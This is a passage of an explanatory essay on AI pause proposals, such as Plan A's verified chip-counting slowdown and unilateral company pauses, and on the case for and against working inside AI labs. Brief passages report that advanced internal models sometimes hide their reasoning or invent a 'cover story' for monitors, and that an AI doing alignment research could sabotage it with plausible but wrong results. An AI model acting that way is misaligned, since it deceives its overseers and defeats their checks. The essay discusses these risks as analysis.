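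Public anger can also lead to a policy campaigners don't want. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought that most politicians see AI and China as separate subjects, and that a candidate looking for a simple answer could promise a government takeover of the AI companies. A takeover would change who controls AI development without necessarily slowing it. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) warns that poorly designed restraints could provoke a backlash and divide people along party lines without improving safety. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

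Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks that getting the public involved is not very dangerous, while some of her acquaintances talk about the public as a "wild and crazy god" whose awakening could lead anywhere. There is little evidence for either view, since no electorate has yet voted on whether to halt frontier AI.

### Plan A and its timetable

*AI 2040: Plan A* works through the later links in detail. The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit known for its earlier forecast *AI 2027*, published the scenario on 9 July 2026. The project presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. The timetable below follows Hamamoto's summary in *What Is AI 2040?* (2026).

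In 2027, Congress passes a transparency law that changes little. AI becomes the biggest issue in the 2028 election, and in 2029 the president proposes a joint slowdown, which China accepts. China's leaders fear social upheaval, rogue AI, and what the United States might do if it reached superintelligence first. Both countries stop all new training while they count each other's chips.

Research restarts in 2030, and AI matches the top human experts in every field in 2035. Developers then stop making it more capable for about five years while they work on alignment, and in 2040 they begin to advance carefully toward superintelligence.

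Four principles govern the period after the restart. Governments slow progress whenever they need more time to be confident of safety. Nearly all AI research becomes public, so that rival companies and outside auditors can raise the alarm. Dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, which prevents a few firms from holding all the power. Finally, governments steer progress towards bigger data centres and away from better algorithms, because people can switch off a data centre but cannot recall a leaked algorithm.

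### Counting the chips

The plan controls AI through hardware. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips. A handful of factories make them, and the data centres that house them are visible from space. In the scenario, the first companies to declare their chips are those that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips, which cost about $100 million. Within a year, the count covers every company with more than 0.001% of the world's computing power, or about 2,800 H100s. Chip suppliers also declare their sales, so analysts can compare the two lists.

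About 1% of the chips sold are missing from the count, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or owners have retired the chips. Inspectors find half of these using satellite images. To find the rest, both governments offer cash and legal amnesty to anyone who comes forward.

In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander (2026) describes both countries then moving the chips into licensed data centres, where the other side's auditors can install monitoring equipment and check that nobody has tampered with it. He gives a slightly lower figure, 98.5%, for the share of chips the countries can trace. The monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare, so a pause agreed before it is ready would have to rely on cruder checks, such as inspectors' visits and purchase records.

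The scenario also gives each side a reason to stay in the deal. China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, each within reach of the rival's military. If the deal collapsed, each country would expect to lose its computing power abroad, because either the rival would seize it or the owner would destroy it first.

Algorithms are harder to police than chips. Carlsmith points out that any computing power outside the agreement can do more as algorithms improve. Suppose a country hides 1% of the world's chips. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, then after about four years the hidden chips can do as much as all the world's chips could at the start. If efficiency grows by only 50% a year, this takes about eleven years. (Both growth rates are invented.) Plan A therefore has to slow algorithmic research as well as count chips.

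According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret Chinese programme using 1.5% of the country's chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The time estimate is less secure than the chip count. *Additional research for Plan A* says team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

Plan A's openness about research is also in dispute. In a LessWrong discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic wanted legal penalties for spreading new AI techniques, because freely published research had made most of the field's advances possible. The critic's version would place American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. Another participant objected that both governments would then learn of any highly efficient algorithm, and each could run it in secret. One of the scenario's authors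 added that limits on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

### The authors' odds, and Plans B, C, D and S

The scenario compares Plan A with other choices open to the United States in 2029. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, estimated how each would turn out if the government attempted it. The last column of the table gives the range of five authors' estimates of how likely each plan is to happen.

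| Plan | Years from AI that automates coding to AI able to take over | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | about 6 | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's programme and use the lead for safety | 2–3 | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | about 1.5 | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
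| C: leading company spends part of its lead on safety | about 1.1 | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | about 1 | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| S: indefinite halt | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate | no separate estimate |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. He still estimates a 28% chance of takeover under Plan A. By his estimates, moving ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would lower the overall risk by 4.7 points. For someone who puts the risk from a race at 1%, the same shift would lower it by at most 0.1 points.

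Plan B has two versions, one limited to cyberattacks and one that includes physical attacks. The authors say it could gain more time than Plan C but carries a high risk of war, and that a government could easily carry out the sabotage without the slowdown. Plans C and C+ depend on work inside companies and on domestic law, which the next two sections cover.

Plan S is closest to what Hendrycks wants. One of the authors told the LessWrong critic that it was a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A". The lack of figures for it therefore leaves a real gap in the comparison, especially for a donor choosing between a campaign for an indefinite halt and one for a slowdown with a timetable.

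### How long to wait, and what to do meanwhile

A longer pause isn't always safer. Alexander gives several reasons to finish the work within a decade or two. An agreement to pause may fall apart. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, and the START treaties on nuclear weapons ended in 2026 after a few decades. Hidden chips also become more dangerous with time, and better technology may eventually let someone train a dangerous AI on a university's computers.

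The last reason is that waiting prolongs exposure to dangers that AI might help to prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Suppose that AI risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, while the other dangers add 0.2 percentage points a year. Waiting then reduces the total risk for about 22 years, until AI risk has fallen to 2% and another year of research would remove less than the other dangers add. These figures are invented, but they fit Alexander's guess that the other dangers allow for decades of delay but not centuries. Bostrom's timing model favours shorter waits because it also counts the people who die each year.

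All of this assumes that research makes progress during the pause. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an older essay, questions this, arguing that alignment and capabilities work are almost inseparable. It cites the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and mostly did theory.

The precedent is weaker now because researchers have models capable of deception to study, and they would keep access to those models under Hendrycks's proposal. But a long freeze could again leave researchers without the right models to study if the frozen ones lacked the dangerous traits of later ones.

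Plan A deals with this by continuing to build better models until they match top human experts. Those AIs then do most of the alignment research inside heavily guarded data centres, where AIs from other companies and countries watch them. According to Plan A, such controls can contain an AI of roughly human ability but would fail against a superintelligence.

Supporters of a much longer halt would use the time differently. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion asked why Plan S left out raising human intelligence, since smarter people might find options nobody has thought of yet. One of the scenario's authors replied that raising intelligence across the whole population would still be very unlikely 60 years from now.

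Someone also has to decide when it is safe to resume. Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which only stops progress, from "green-lighting", which approves the next step. An international body that approves new models may need to see their algorithms, and countries that distrust each other will hesitate to share them. A campaign can focus on stopping and leave the question of resuming for later, but that question quickly becomes urgent if some development starts to get around the halt.

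Carlsmith nonetheless makes a strong case for "building the brakes", meaning the ability to stop if evidence shows that it is necessary. He argues that anyone who thinks such evidence might appear but still opposes having brakes is accepting that "our plan is to die". This argument does not require a high risk estimate, so it gives even someone who would not pause today a reason to support work on chip tracking and monitoring equipment.

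### A company that stops first

An agreement between governments may take years, but a company can stop its own training next week. The usual objection to a company pausing alone is that its competitors will catch up. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) argues that a company needs a lead to take burdensome precautions such as closer monitoring, so if the leaders paused, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Decker sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post.

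Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks this objection works only against a crude kind of pause. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a company that stops all its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments too. It keeps its staff and moves them to alignment and products, so it can keep earning money and restart later. It defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with rivals. It also offers to refine that definition later with other companies and countries. If the pause does not lead others to stop, the company resumes training.

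The condition for ending a pause affects how likely other companies must be to join for the pause to be worth trying. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) imagined about an 80% chance of things going well if Anthropic built advanced AI quickly, and 60% if another company did. Suppose that a pause by everyone would raise the chance to 95%, a figure invented here for illustration. If Anthropic stopped for good, its pause would improve the chance of a good outcome only if the others were more than 57% likely to follow.

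Now suppose that Anthropic resumes after two months if nobody follows, and that the lost time lowers its 80% to 78%. The pause is then worth trying if the chance that the others follow is above 12%. If the delay instead lowered the 80% to 70%, the threshold would rise to 40%. The case for Irving's plan therefore depends heavily on how much damage a short delay does.

This is a serious worry because leads are small. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic nevertheless announced in November 2026 that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It did so to improve security and alignment, regardless of what other companies did, so the delay didn't test Irving's proposal.

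It did expose a difficulty that his proposal shares. Competitors have less reason to follow a company's pause if they can't tell whether it has really stopped. One reader asked how outsiders could know that Anthropic had not just finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work. Another expected an employee to reveal a fake pause.

Some people prefer a conditional pledge, in which each company promises to pause if the others do, to an immediate stop. Irving disputes that such a pledge is always easier to obtain, though it seems easier because companies give up nothing until everyone agrees. Unlike a decision to stop now, the pledge requires a company to act later on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will respond, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

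Irving's pause still requires the company to make a judgment about its rivals, but only at the end of the pause. If the evidence is unclear and the company does nothing, it stays paused under his version, whereas under a pledge everyone keeps racing. His version is therefore more likely to produce a halt, but also to leave a careful company waiting while a careless one catches up. A deadline fixed in advance would limit how much of its lead the company loses, although rivals could then wait for the deadline to pass.

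### Surveillance, delayed benefits and a sudden jump

Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink and now runs Science Corporation, objected on a DealBook panel with Hendrycks that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". Whether he is right depends on how much hardware it takes to train a dangerous model. At Plan A's threshold of 2,800 H100s, inspectors would monitor businesses that own millions of dollars' worth of specialised equipment, not private homes.

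But hardware and algorithms improve. Alexander, who supports Plan A, accepts that stopping this completely could require measures that seem authoritarian, or a general economic slowdown. So Hodak's objection is weak in the first years of a pause but grows stronger each year. It applies more to Hendrycks's indefinite halt than to a slowdown meant to end by 2040.

Carlsmith is mainly concerned about power, because an international system that controls training tends to concentrate AI development in a few hands, and restraint may give authoritarian governments an advantage. Plan A is meant to avoid this by publishing research and helping many companies reach the frontier, but it only works if governments stick to the plan when secrecy would benefit them.

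A pause would also delay any benefits of more advanced AI. Hendrycks's exemptions would protect some of them, and he claims that frontier companies other than Google have very few people working on healthcare, and that some have at most one. Small healthcare teams are weak evidence that little would be lost in a pause, because doctors and biologists can use general-purpose models sold mainly to programmers.

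*But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* argues that even the sick and dying would have better odds with alternatives such as brain preservation than with superintelligence. It adds that nobody has asked them whether they want to put their families in danger for a possible cure. The comparison of odds assumes that superintelligence would almost certainly be hostile or indifferent, so a patient who puts that risk at 1% would reasonably choose differently.

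When a pause ends, progress may resume in a jump. If companies keep buying chips and improving algorithms during the pause, they can train a much more capable model once it ends than they could before it began. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year and a company doubles its stock of chips during a two-year pause. Its first training run after the pause could then be effectively 18 times as large as its last one before it. Society would have little time to adapt, and safety researchers would not get to study the intermediate models that might have shown early signs of danger.

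A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* made the related point that a pause may delay powerful AI while shortening the most dangerous period before it arrives. Plan A limits the jump by raising the permitted level of capability in steps, at the same rate in both countries. A pause with a fixed end date and no limits afterwards lacks this protection.

### Whether anyone would start again

Grace argues that stopping dangerous AI soon is far more important than avoiding too much regulation. She calls the stakes of overregulating "minuscule" next to those of underregulating, and says badly aimed rules mostly cause unintended slowing, which she also considers a small harm. She compares the worry that AI development would stay stopped for an extremely long time to a person on fire refusing to be put out for fear of never getting warm again. She thinks such a long stop is unlikely because,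 if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people won't forget about it.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a LessWrong post published twenty days later, holds that a pause now would probably mean never building superintelligence, and that this would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. It attributes AI progress to two forces, the long-run improvement of chips known as Moore's law and the rapid growth of investment. Investment depends on momentum and the mood of the markets, so a pause would frighten investors away and bring on an "AI winter", a long period with little money or interest.

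Their factual disagreement is over whether AI development would restart after a pause. Too much regulation would sacrifice some years of benefits if development restarted, and all the benefits superintelligence could have brought if it didn't.

Let *q* be the chance that development never restarts. As before, *a* is the risk if the race continues and *b* is the risk after a pause, here assuming that development restarts. Let *u* be the value of a future without superintelligence, on a scale where catastrophe is 0 and a good future with superintelligence is 1. Provided that *u* is below 1 − *b*, and leaving aside the cost of the delay itself, the pause is better when

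*q* < (*a* − *b*)/(1 − *b* − *u*).

If *a* is 20%, *b* is 10% and a future without superintelligence is worth nothing, the pause is better as long as the chance of never restarting is below 11%. If that future is worth half as much as the best one, the limit rises to 25%. If it is worth at least 80% as much, the pause is never worse than racing, because even never restarting is at least as good as racing. So someone who shares wolajacy's values could still support a pause if convinced by Grace's prediction about restarting.

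Neither post settles the prediction. Investors can lose interest in a technology, but Moore's law would make chips cheaper and let a smaller group of investors restart the work later, which weakens the case for "never". A long delay is more likely on wolajacy's own account of progress. A pause that lets companies sell inference, as Hendrycks's does, would also preserve customers and revenue, which should make a restart easier.

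Grace's claim about badly aimed rules has an exception. Rules that slow only careful developers can let a careless one take the lead, which is much more harmful than losing a few years.

### When pause advocacy does well and when it does badly

Pause advocacy does well if the race is much more dangerous than a slowdown, as Lifland's estimates of 25% and 72% imply. It also needs two other conditions to hold: training must require large numbers of traceable chips throughout the pause, and researchers must be able to use the extra years to improve alignment. An international slowdown also requires China to prefer an enforced tie to a race it is losing. The AI Futures Project thinks China could plausibly agree, but a Chinese breakthrough would weaken its motive to do so.

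Pause advocacy does badly if the risk is around 1%, because most of the sacrifice then adds very little safety. Even when the risk is high, it can fail if only careful developers stop, if efficient algorithms make chip counts useless within a few years, or if a stop would be permanent.

People who share a high risk estimate may have reason to support different pauses. Someone who expects American companies to follow a leader but doubts that China would sign a treaty has more reason to press Anthropic or OpenAI for a conditional pause than to campaign for Plan A. Someone who thinks alignment will take several decades needs something closer to Plan S, and must accept the growing surveillance that Hodak warns about or find another way to keep cheap hardware from becoming dangerous. Someone unsure about nearly all of this can still support the monitoring technology, which any verified pause would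 need and which would take a year or two to prepare.

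## What working inside AI labs does and where it can fail

Without a pause, AI companies will keep building more capable models, and their own employees will be best placed to make those models safer. Some employees test models for deception, some decide how to train them, and some try to persuade executives to delay a release. This work lowers the risk of catastrophe only if it does more good than the same person could do elsewhere and that good outweighs the help the person gives the company in speeding up its AI development.

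Many people who choose to work inside AI labs are as worried as those who campaign for a pause. Joe Carlsmith, who argues for "building the brakes", led research on AI risk at the foundation Open Philanthropy before he joined Anthropic in November 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in the double digits and says that nobody, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He joined because he thought it might still be the best way for him to help, and he said he would leave if he decided the move was a mistake.

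### Research that needs the newest models

The most dangerous models often exist only inside the companies that train them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An employee can study such a model months before outsiders can, and can change its training to see what makes it more deceptive. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argues in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that safety-minded researchers should quit, but he grants that insiders have vastly more information and resources than the public.

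Alignment research inside a lab reduces the risk only if it depends on access that outsiders lack, the company publishes the results or acts on them, and the results hold for the next, more capable model. It can also speed up the AI race, because a model that follows instructions reliably is safer in some ways but also sells better.

Researchers who leave AI labs can join groups such as LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that Bengio founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to its work in October 2026. Bengio's open letter is partly a recruiting appeal for LawZero and similar groups. A researcher whose project could run on public models would lose little by moving, but one who studies how a company's unreleased model behaves would have to stop that work.

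In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026), who left in August 2026, describes former colleagues who feel trapped between being replaced by less conscientious people and possibly taking part in enormous harm. How much the worry about replacement should count depends on who the replacement would be. Suppose a researcher's work removes 0.010 percentage points of risk, a replacement would remove 0.008, and the researcher could remove 0.005 at a nonprofit. Staying then removes only 0.002 points more than the replacement would, so leaving does more good. If the replacement would remove 0.002, staying adds 0.008 and is the better choice.

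### Writing a model's character

AI companies write documents, called constitutions or model specs, that describe how a model should behave, and train the model to follow them. Carlsmith went to Anthropic to help with Claude's constitution. He considers this work an unprecedented technical and philosophical challenge that grows more serious as models surpass human abilities.

He also grants the important objection that most of the danger from misaligned AI comes from models that disobey even well-written instructions. One sentence is enough to forbid a model to take over the world, but the hard part is building a model that obeys it. If nine tenths of the risk comes from models that disobey the document, even a perfect document removes at most a tenth of the risk.

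Work on a model's character reduces the risk substantially only if training reliably instils the traits the lab has written down, and if those traits persist in untested situations. Someone who doubts this would do better to work on training methods, or on ways to check whether a model actually has the values its answers express.

### Influence over budgets and releases

In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Alexander argues that persuading a company to spend more on safety is routine. AI companies already have alignment teams, and he assumes they hold meetings to decide how many resources those teams get. An employee with a good argument only has to influence meetings that would take place anyway.

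*A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, an open letter Shaya Zarkesh published in November 2026, contains evidence both for and against this view. Zarkesh had trained models to operate computers and then led a research infrastructure team, and left Anthropic about three months before publishing the letter. Zarkesh (2026) credits Anthropic with delaying its next frontier training run, admitting outside evaluators and moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

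But Zarkesh was disturbed by how much it seemed to take before Anthropic would risk falling behind. By his account, the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see faster progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. It also removed a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions.

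Both halves of this account can be true if employees have real influence over decisions that cost the company a moderate amount of money, but little over decisions that could make it lose its competitive position. Carlsmith is wary of any story about inside influence that relies on Anthropic accepting crippling commercial losses, and Benton thinks competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. Influence over budgets and releases is therefore much more useful if many decisions the company can afford add up to enough safety than if safety eventually depends on one very expensive decision.

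Such a decision may be close. More than two dozen sources told Mills that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Some insiders think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal is to use future frontier models only internally. Researchers and other employees said they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

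OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Neither reply commits the company to withholding a particular model. The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how many of their colleagues agree.

### Telling outsiders what is happening

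The interviews with Mills are also an example of employees using inside information, since the public would otherwise know little about the unreleased models. Carlsmith lists sharing evidence of danger with the public and officials among the good things that people at AI companies are unusually well placed to do. A warning lowers the risk only if employees are free to give it, people believe it, and someone outside the lab has the power to respond.

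Carlsmith negotiated some freedom to speak publicly before he started at Anthropic. He needs the company's approval to write about his own work there, but can otherwise publish as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He still expects confidentiality, social pressure and lack of time to limit what he says. He also thinks Anthropic should choose carefully when to warn of danger, because its credibility is limited.

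Benton doubts that governments will restrain AI while outsiders can't see what is happening in frontier development. A company could lose control of its systems, or its AI could begin improving itself very rapidly, without the public ever knowing. He moved to the testing organisation METR to show that independent checks are possible. His time at Anthropic should make him better at that work, so some of the benefit of working at a lab may come after someone leaves.

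### Spending a lead on safety

The most ambitious case for steering AI from inside the labs concerns the last months before superintelligence. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a "Plan C" for a world in which campaigners have failed to win a global pause. The plan combines several of the AI Futures Project's fallback plans.

In Plan C, the leading companies that take alignment seriously agree among themselves to pause for as long as their joint lead over the next competitor lasts. They "burn the lead" by putting their effort into alignment research. Just before the competitor catches up, they release a superintelligence that they hope is aligned. The pause might last six months if one careful company is ahead, or only two months if two careful companies share the lead.

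Two or six months is very little time for human researchers, but Alexander wants the companies to stop when their models are on the brink of superintelligence, so that the models can do much of the work. He suggests measuring the difficulty of alignment by how hard it would be for 10,000 copies of an advanced model to solve in a subjective century. Each copy would have to work 200 times as fast as a person to fit that century into six months, and 600 times as fast to fit it into two.

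Faster thinking speeds up only part of research. Suppose that models do nine tenths of the work 50 times as fast as people, while the remaining tenth, such as waiting for experiments and human checks, takes as long as before. A 100-day project then takes 11.8 days, which is about 8.5 times as fast. The table compares this with using the lead today, assuming that current models double the speed of research. All these speeds are invented.

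| Lead | Equivalent human research if spent today | Equivalent human research if spent on the brink of superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4 months | 17 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 51 months |

Whether 51 months is enough depends on how hard alignment is. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks highly of the company's approach if alignment is difficult but achievable with that approach. If the problem is much harder than that, he thinks the outlook is grim for everyone. Progress also has to be gradual. Alexander assumes that for about a year, jumps as large as a new generation of GPT will take months, before any period in which they take days. Without that year, a company might pass the critical point before it could stop.

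Waiting for more capable models also makes the research more dangerous. Sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. A misaligned model could do the same with alignment research, producing results that look right but are wrong. The company would then release a dangerous system believing it was safe, which is worse than having no results.

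Carlsmith has worked at length on a plan of this kind, which he summarises as either getting lucky or having AIs solve the problem. He thinks it is more promising than some prominent critics do, but nowhere near good enough. Researchers would struggle to judge the AIs' work, and they could not learn by trial and error from a failure that ended civilisation.

### Why precautions need a lead

Decker's argument that a company needs a lead to take burdensome precautions also explains why some people want careful companies to move fast now. Decker adds that the company needs some market power. Monitoring training more closely costs money, as does delaying whenever something looks risky. If precautions cost 10% of revenue, a company with a 30% profit margin can pay for them, but one whose rivals have driven its margin down to 5% would lose money.

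On this view, even an employee who improves a careful company's products helps pay for safety. But a lead over competitors and a healthy profit margin only give the company the time and money for precautions, and it still has to choose to take them.

Decker also argues that nobody will be able to prove that alignment is solved, because people will have to rely on AIs to check other AIs, and the checkers might be scheming too. He uses this against pause advocacy, since a pause that lasted until somebody had proof would never end. The lack of proof is equally a problem for Plan C, because if there is no test that the model must pass, the company releases it when the competitor is about to catch up, whether or not the research has worked.

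### Whether the company would stop

Plan C depends on a company giving up most of its lead when that lead is most valuable. A company that waits for more capable models will find the right moment hard to recognise, because next month's models will always be more useful for research than this month's. It will therefore always have a reason to keep waiting, until it is too late.

The company also has to estimate its lead. If it believes it is six months ahead but is only three months ahead, the competitor will release its own system halfway through the research. Irving's observation that companies seldom act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals applies here too.

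Benton points out that companies agreeing to a joint pause would also currently risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude. They would have to trust each other, because any agreement leaves room for judgment, and Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's distrust of its competitors would make that difficult. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

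This doubt changes the comparison between Ana and Ben, the invented pair who both put the overall risk at 20%. Ana gave alignment a 40% chance of success within a short lead, and Ben gave it 80%. Suppose those figures assume that the company stops to work on safety, and that Ana and Ben both think the chance of success is 10% if it doesn't. Let *h* be the chance that it stops.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
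| Risk if the race continues and the company certainly stops (*h* = 100%) | 30% | 18% |
| Risk if the race continues and the company is as likely as not to stop (*h* = 50%) | 37.5% | 49.5% |
| Risk after a pause | 5% | 38% |
| Reduction in the risk of the race from raising *h* by ten points | 1.5 points | 6.3 points |

Ben had ruled out pause advocacy because he thought a pause would raise the risk. But if he thinks the company is only 50% likely to stop, he should prefer the pause. He has reason to prefer the race only if he puts that chance at 68% or higher. Optimism about alignment therefore supports steering a company from inside only if it comes with a good deal of trust in that company.

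### The effect on the race

A safety-minded company can also speed up the AI race. Carlsmith grants that frontier companies worsen competition and bring dangerous AI closer, and that an employee by default strengthens whatever the company does. He still thinks Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation. He feels worse about AI development when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he acknowledges that a fair comparison has to include what its staff would be doing instead. He adds that whether Anthropic does more good than harm wouldn't settle his own choice, because a person can do good work at an organisation that does harm overall.

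Zarkesh left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. He thinks the company accelerated the race by advancing the state of the art and by giving OpenAI and Google a reason to concentrate on self-improving AI. He says it also helped Chinese developers through distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output.

He connects this acceleration with the company's opinion of its competitors. Anthropic justifies building powerful AI largely by saying that it doesn't trust others to lead. Thinking better of them would make its own work harder to justify, so it has an incentive to keep thinking badly of them.

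Amodei has defended Anthropic's pace as a "race to the top", in which the leader's safety techniques spread to its rivals. Zarkesh replies that it is hard to lead by example after alienating the people you hoped to influence, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic离职研究员* (2026). Carlsmith and Zarkesh both have to imagine how things would have gone without Anthropic. But the policy changes Zarkesh describes did happen, and they all favoured keeping up with the competition.

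A longer lead may or may not make up for a faster race. Suppose a careful company's efforts lengthen its lead from two months to six but bring the critical moment forward by a year. At the research speeds in the earlier table, the four extra months are worth 34 months of human research. The lost year would have been worth 24 months, because models at that stage only double the speed of research. The company's efforts are a net gain if it is certain to spend its lead on safety, but an expected loss if the chance of that is below about 71%.

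### Credibility, pay and loyalty

When a respected safety researcher takes a job at an AI company, outsiders may conclude that the company is safe. Carlsmith grants that joining Anthropic could lead people to trust it more than they should, and he published his reasons partly to limit this. He also acknowledges that he is adding to the number of safety researchers concentrated at one company, where they may come to think alike and hesitate to criticise it.

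Many safety-minded people at AI companies would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence to the current race, and they should say so publicly, according to a post narrated on the podcast *LessWrong (Curated & Popular)* (2025). Speaking out would make it harder for a company to present their employment as an endorsement, though they might lose influence over their managers.

Pay is another source of bias. Employees who hold company shares lose money when the company makes an expensive decision in favour of safety. Carlsmith tries to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares fall, but he recognises that some bias may remain.

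Loyalty and pride in one's work may distort judgment more than money does. Bengio says that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing research he loved. Zarkesh found it deeply unsettling to consider that work he was proud of might have made the world worse, and says he didn't see the extent of his motivated reasoning until he left. According to IT之家, he called Anthropic's culture a "hive mind" while he still worked there.

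These accounts come from people who changed their minds. Employees who considered the same doubts and had good reasons to stay are less likely to publish an open letter about it. People who leave also have a motive to believe that leaving was right. So the testimony is good evidence that working inside a lab can distort judgment, but weak evidence of how often it does. To guard against this, Carlsmith published his main views before joining and aims to keep talking to people who disagree with him.

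### The lesser evil

All of this assumes that taking part in the race is acceptable if it lowers the risk. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, objects to this reasoning in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He compares Plan C with an openly nationalistic call for American dominance in AI and finds the tone very different but the logic the same: powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good ones, and so we must build it before the bad ones do, which every side in a race can sincerely believe.

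Buterin draws on Alexander's own earlier distinction between asymmetric and symmetric weapons. An asymmetric weapon works better for people who are right. Honest debate is one example, because people who are right can offer stronger evidence. A symmetric weapon, such as violence, works equally well for anybody. Racing looks like a symmetric weapon, since chips and fast training methods help a careless company as much as a careful one.

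Buterin also thinks people should act in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same, and he thinks Plan C fails this test. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) summarises his argument that several groups adopting the plan would end up racing one another, each seeing the others' speed as a threat. He suggests that workers who find frontier development too dangerous could leave and publicly explain why, or move to work entirely for social benefit.

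Alexander replies that he most wants a global pause or, failing that, a pause among the most careful companies. He objects only to the idea that the better side should surrender if both efforts fail. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes his comparisons: he supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army, and would not want a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

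Ben Pace thinks other comparisons fit better. In one, Mexican drug cartels arm themselves to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether a government that had defeated the cartels should reward the citizens' militia or arrest it too. In another, an employee of an AI safety company has to decide whether to stay after the company starts building a doomsday device. A competitor is already building one, and the company argues that its own people are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety.

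Unlike Alexander's comparisons, Pace's reflect the danger that a careful company's superintelligence might kill everyone even if the company meant well. Ukraine's army, by contrast, doesn't endanger all of humanity by defending Ukraine. But the government in Pace's example has already defeated the cartels and can arrest the second militia too. Alexander is writing about the situation of an Anthropic employee, who can't stop OpenAI or a Chinese project. Pace's example suits a government that can restrain every AI company, which would have no good reason to exempt the most careful one.

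Carlsmith offers a partial answer to Buterin's test. Acting as you would want everyone to act makes sense if others are likely to reason the same way, but some competitors say they will keep going whatever anyone else does, so one company's restraint wouldn't change their choice. This is a reasonable defence of racing against a developer that has no interest in stopping. It is a weaker reason for Anthropic and OpenAI to race each other, since the heads of both say they want to slow down.

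In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares, writing as So8res, is unsure whether it is moral to build such a technology on the grounds that you would do it more safely than competitors. But he argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility also takes on a greater one, to do everything possible to change the circumstances. By this standard, a company can't use the race as an excuse while doing little to end it.

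### Whether a moral limit fits into a risk calculation

One way to include the moral objection is to count taking part as a harm and subtract it from the benefits. The result then depends on how serious that harm is judged to be, which risk estimates can't determine. With about 8 billion people alive, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point saves 80 lives in expectation, so if taking part is as bad as causing one death, almost any useful safety work outweighs it. But if it is as bad as adding a full percentage point of extinction risk, equivalent to 80 million deaths, hardly any employee could do enough good to justify joining.

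The other way is to treat the objection as a limit that rules out some options before any calculation begins. Most people think a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with the organs, even though more people would live. Someone may likewise believe it is wrong to help build a machine that could kill everyone without their consent, even if helping would slightly lower the total risk. Mowshowitz doesn't base his ethics on rules of this kind, but he thinks building such a machine would break them.

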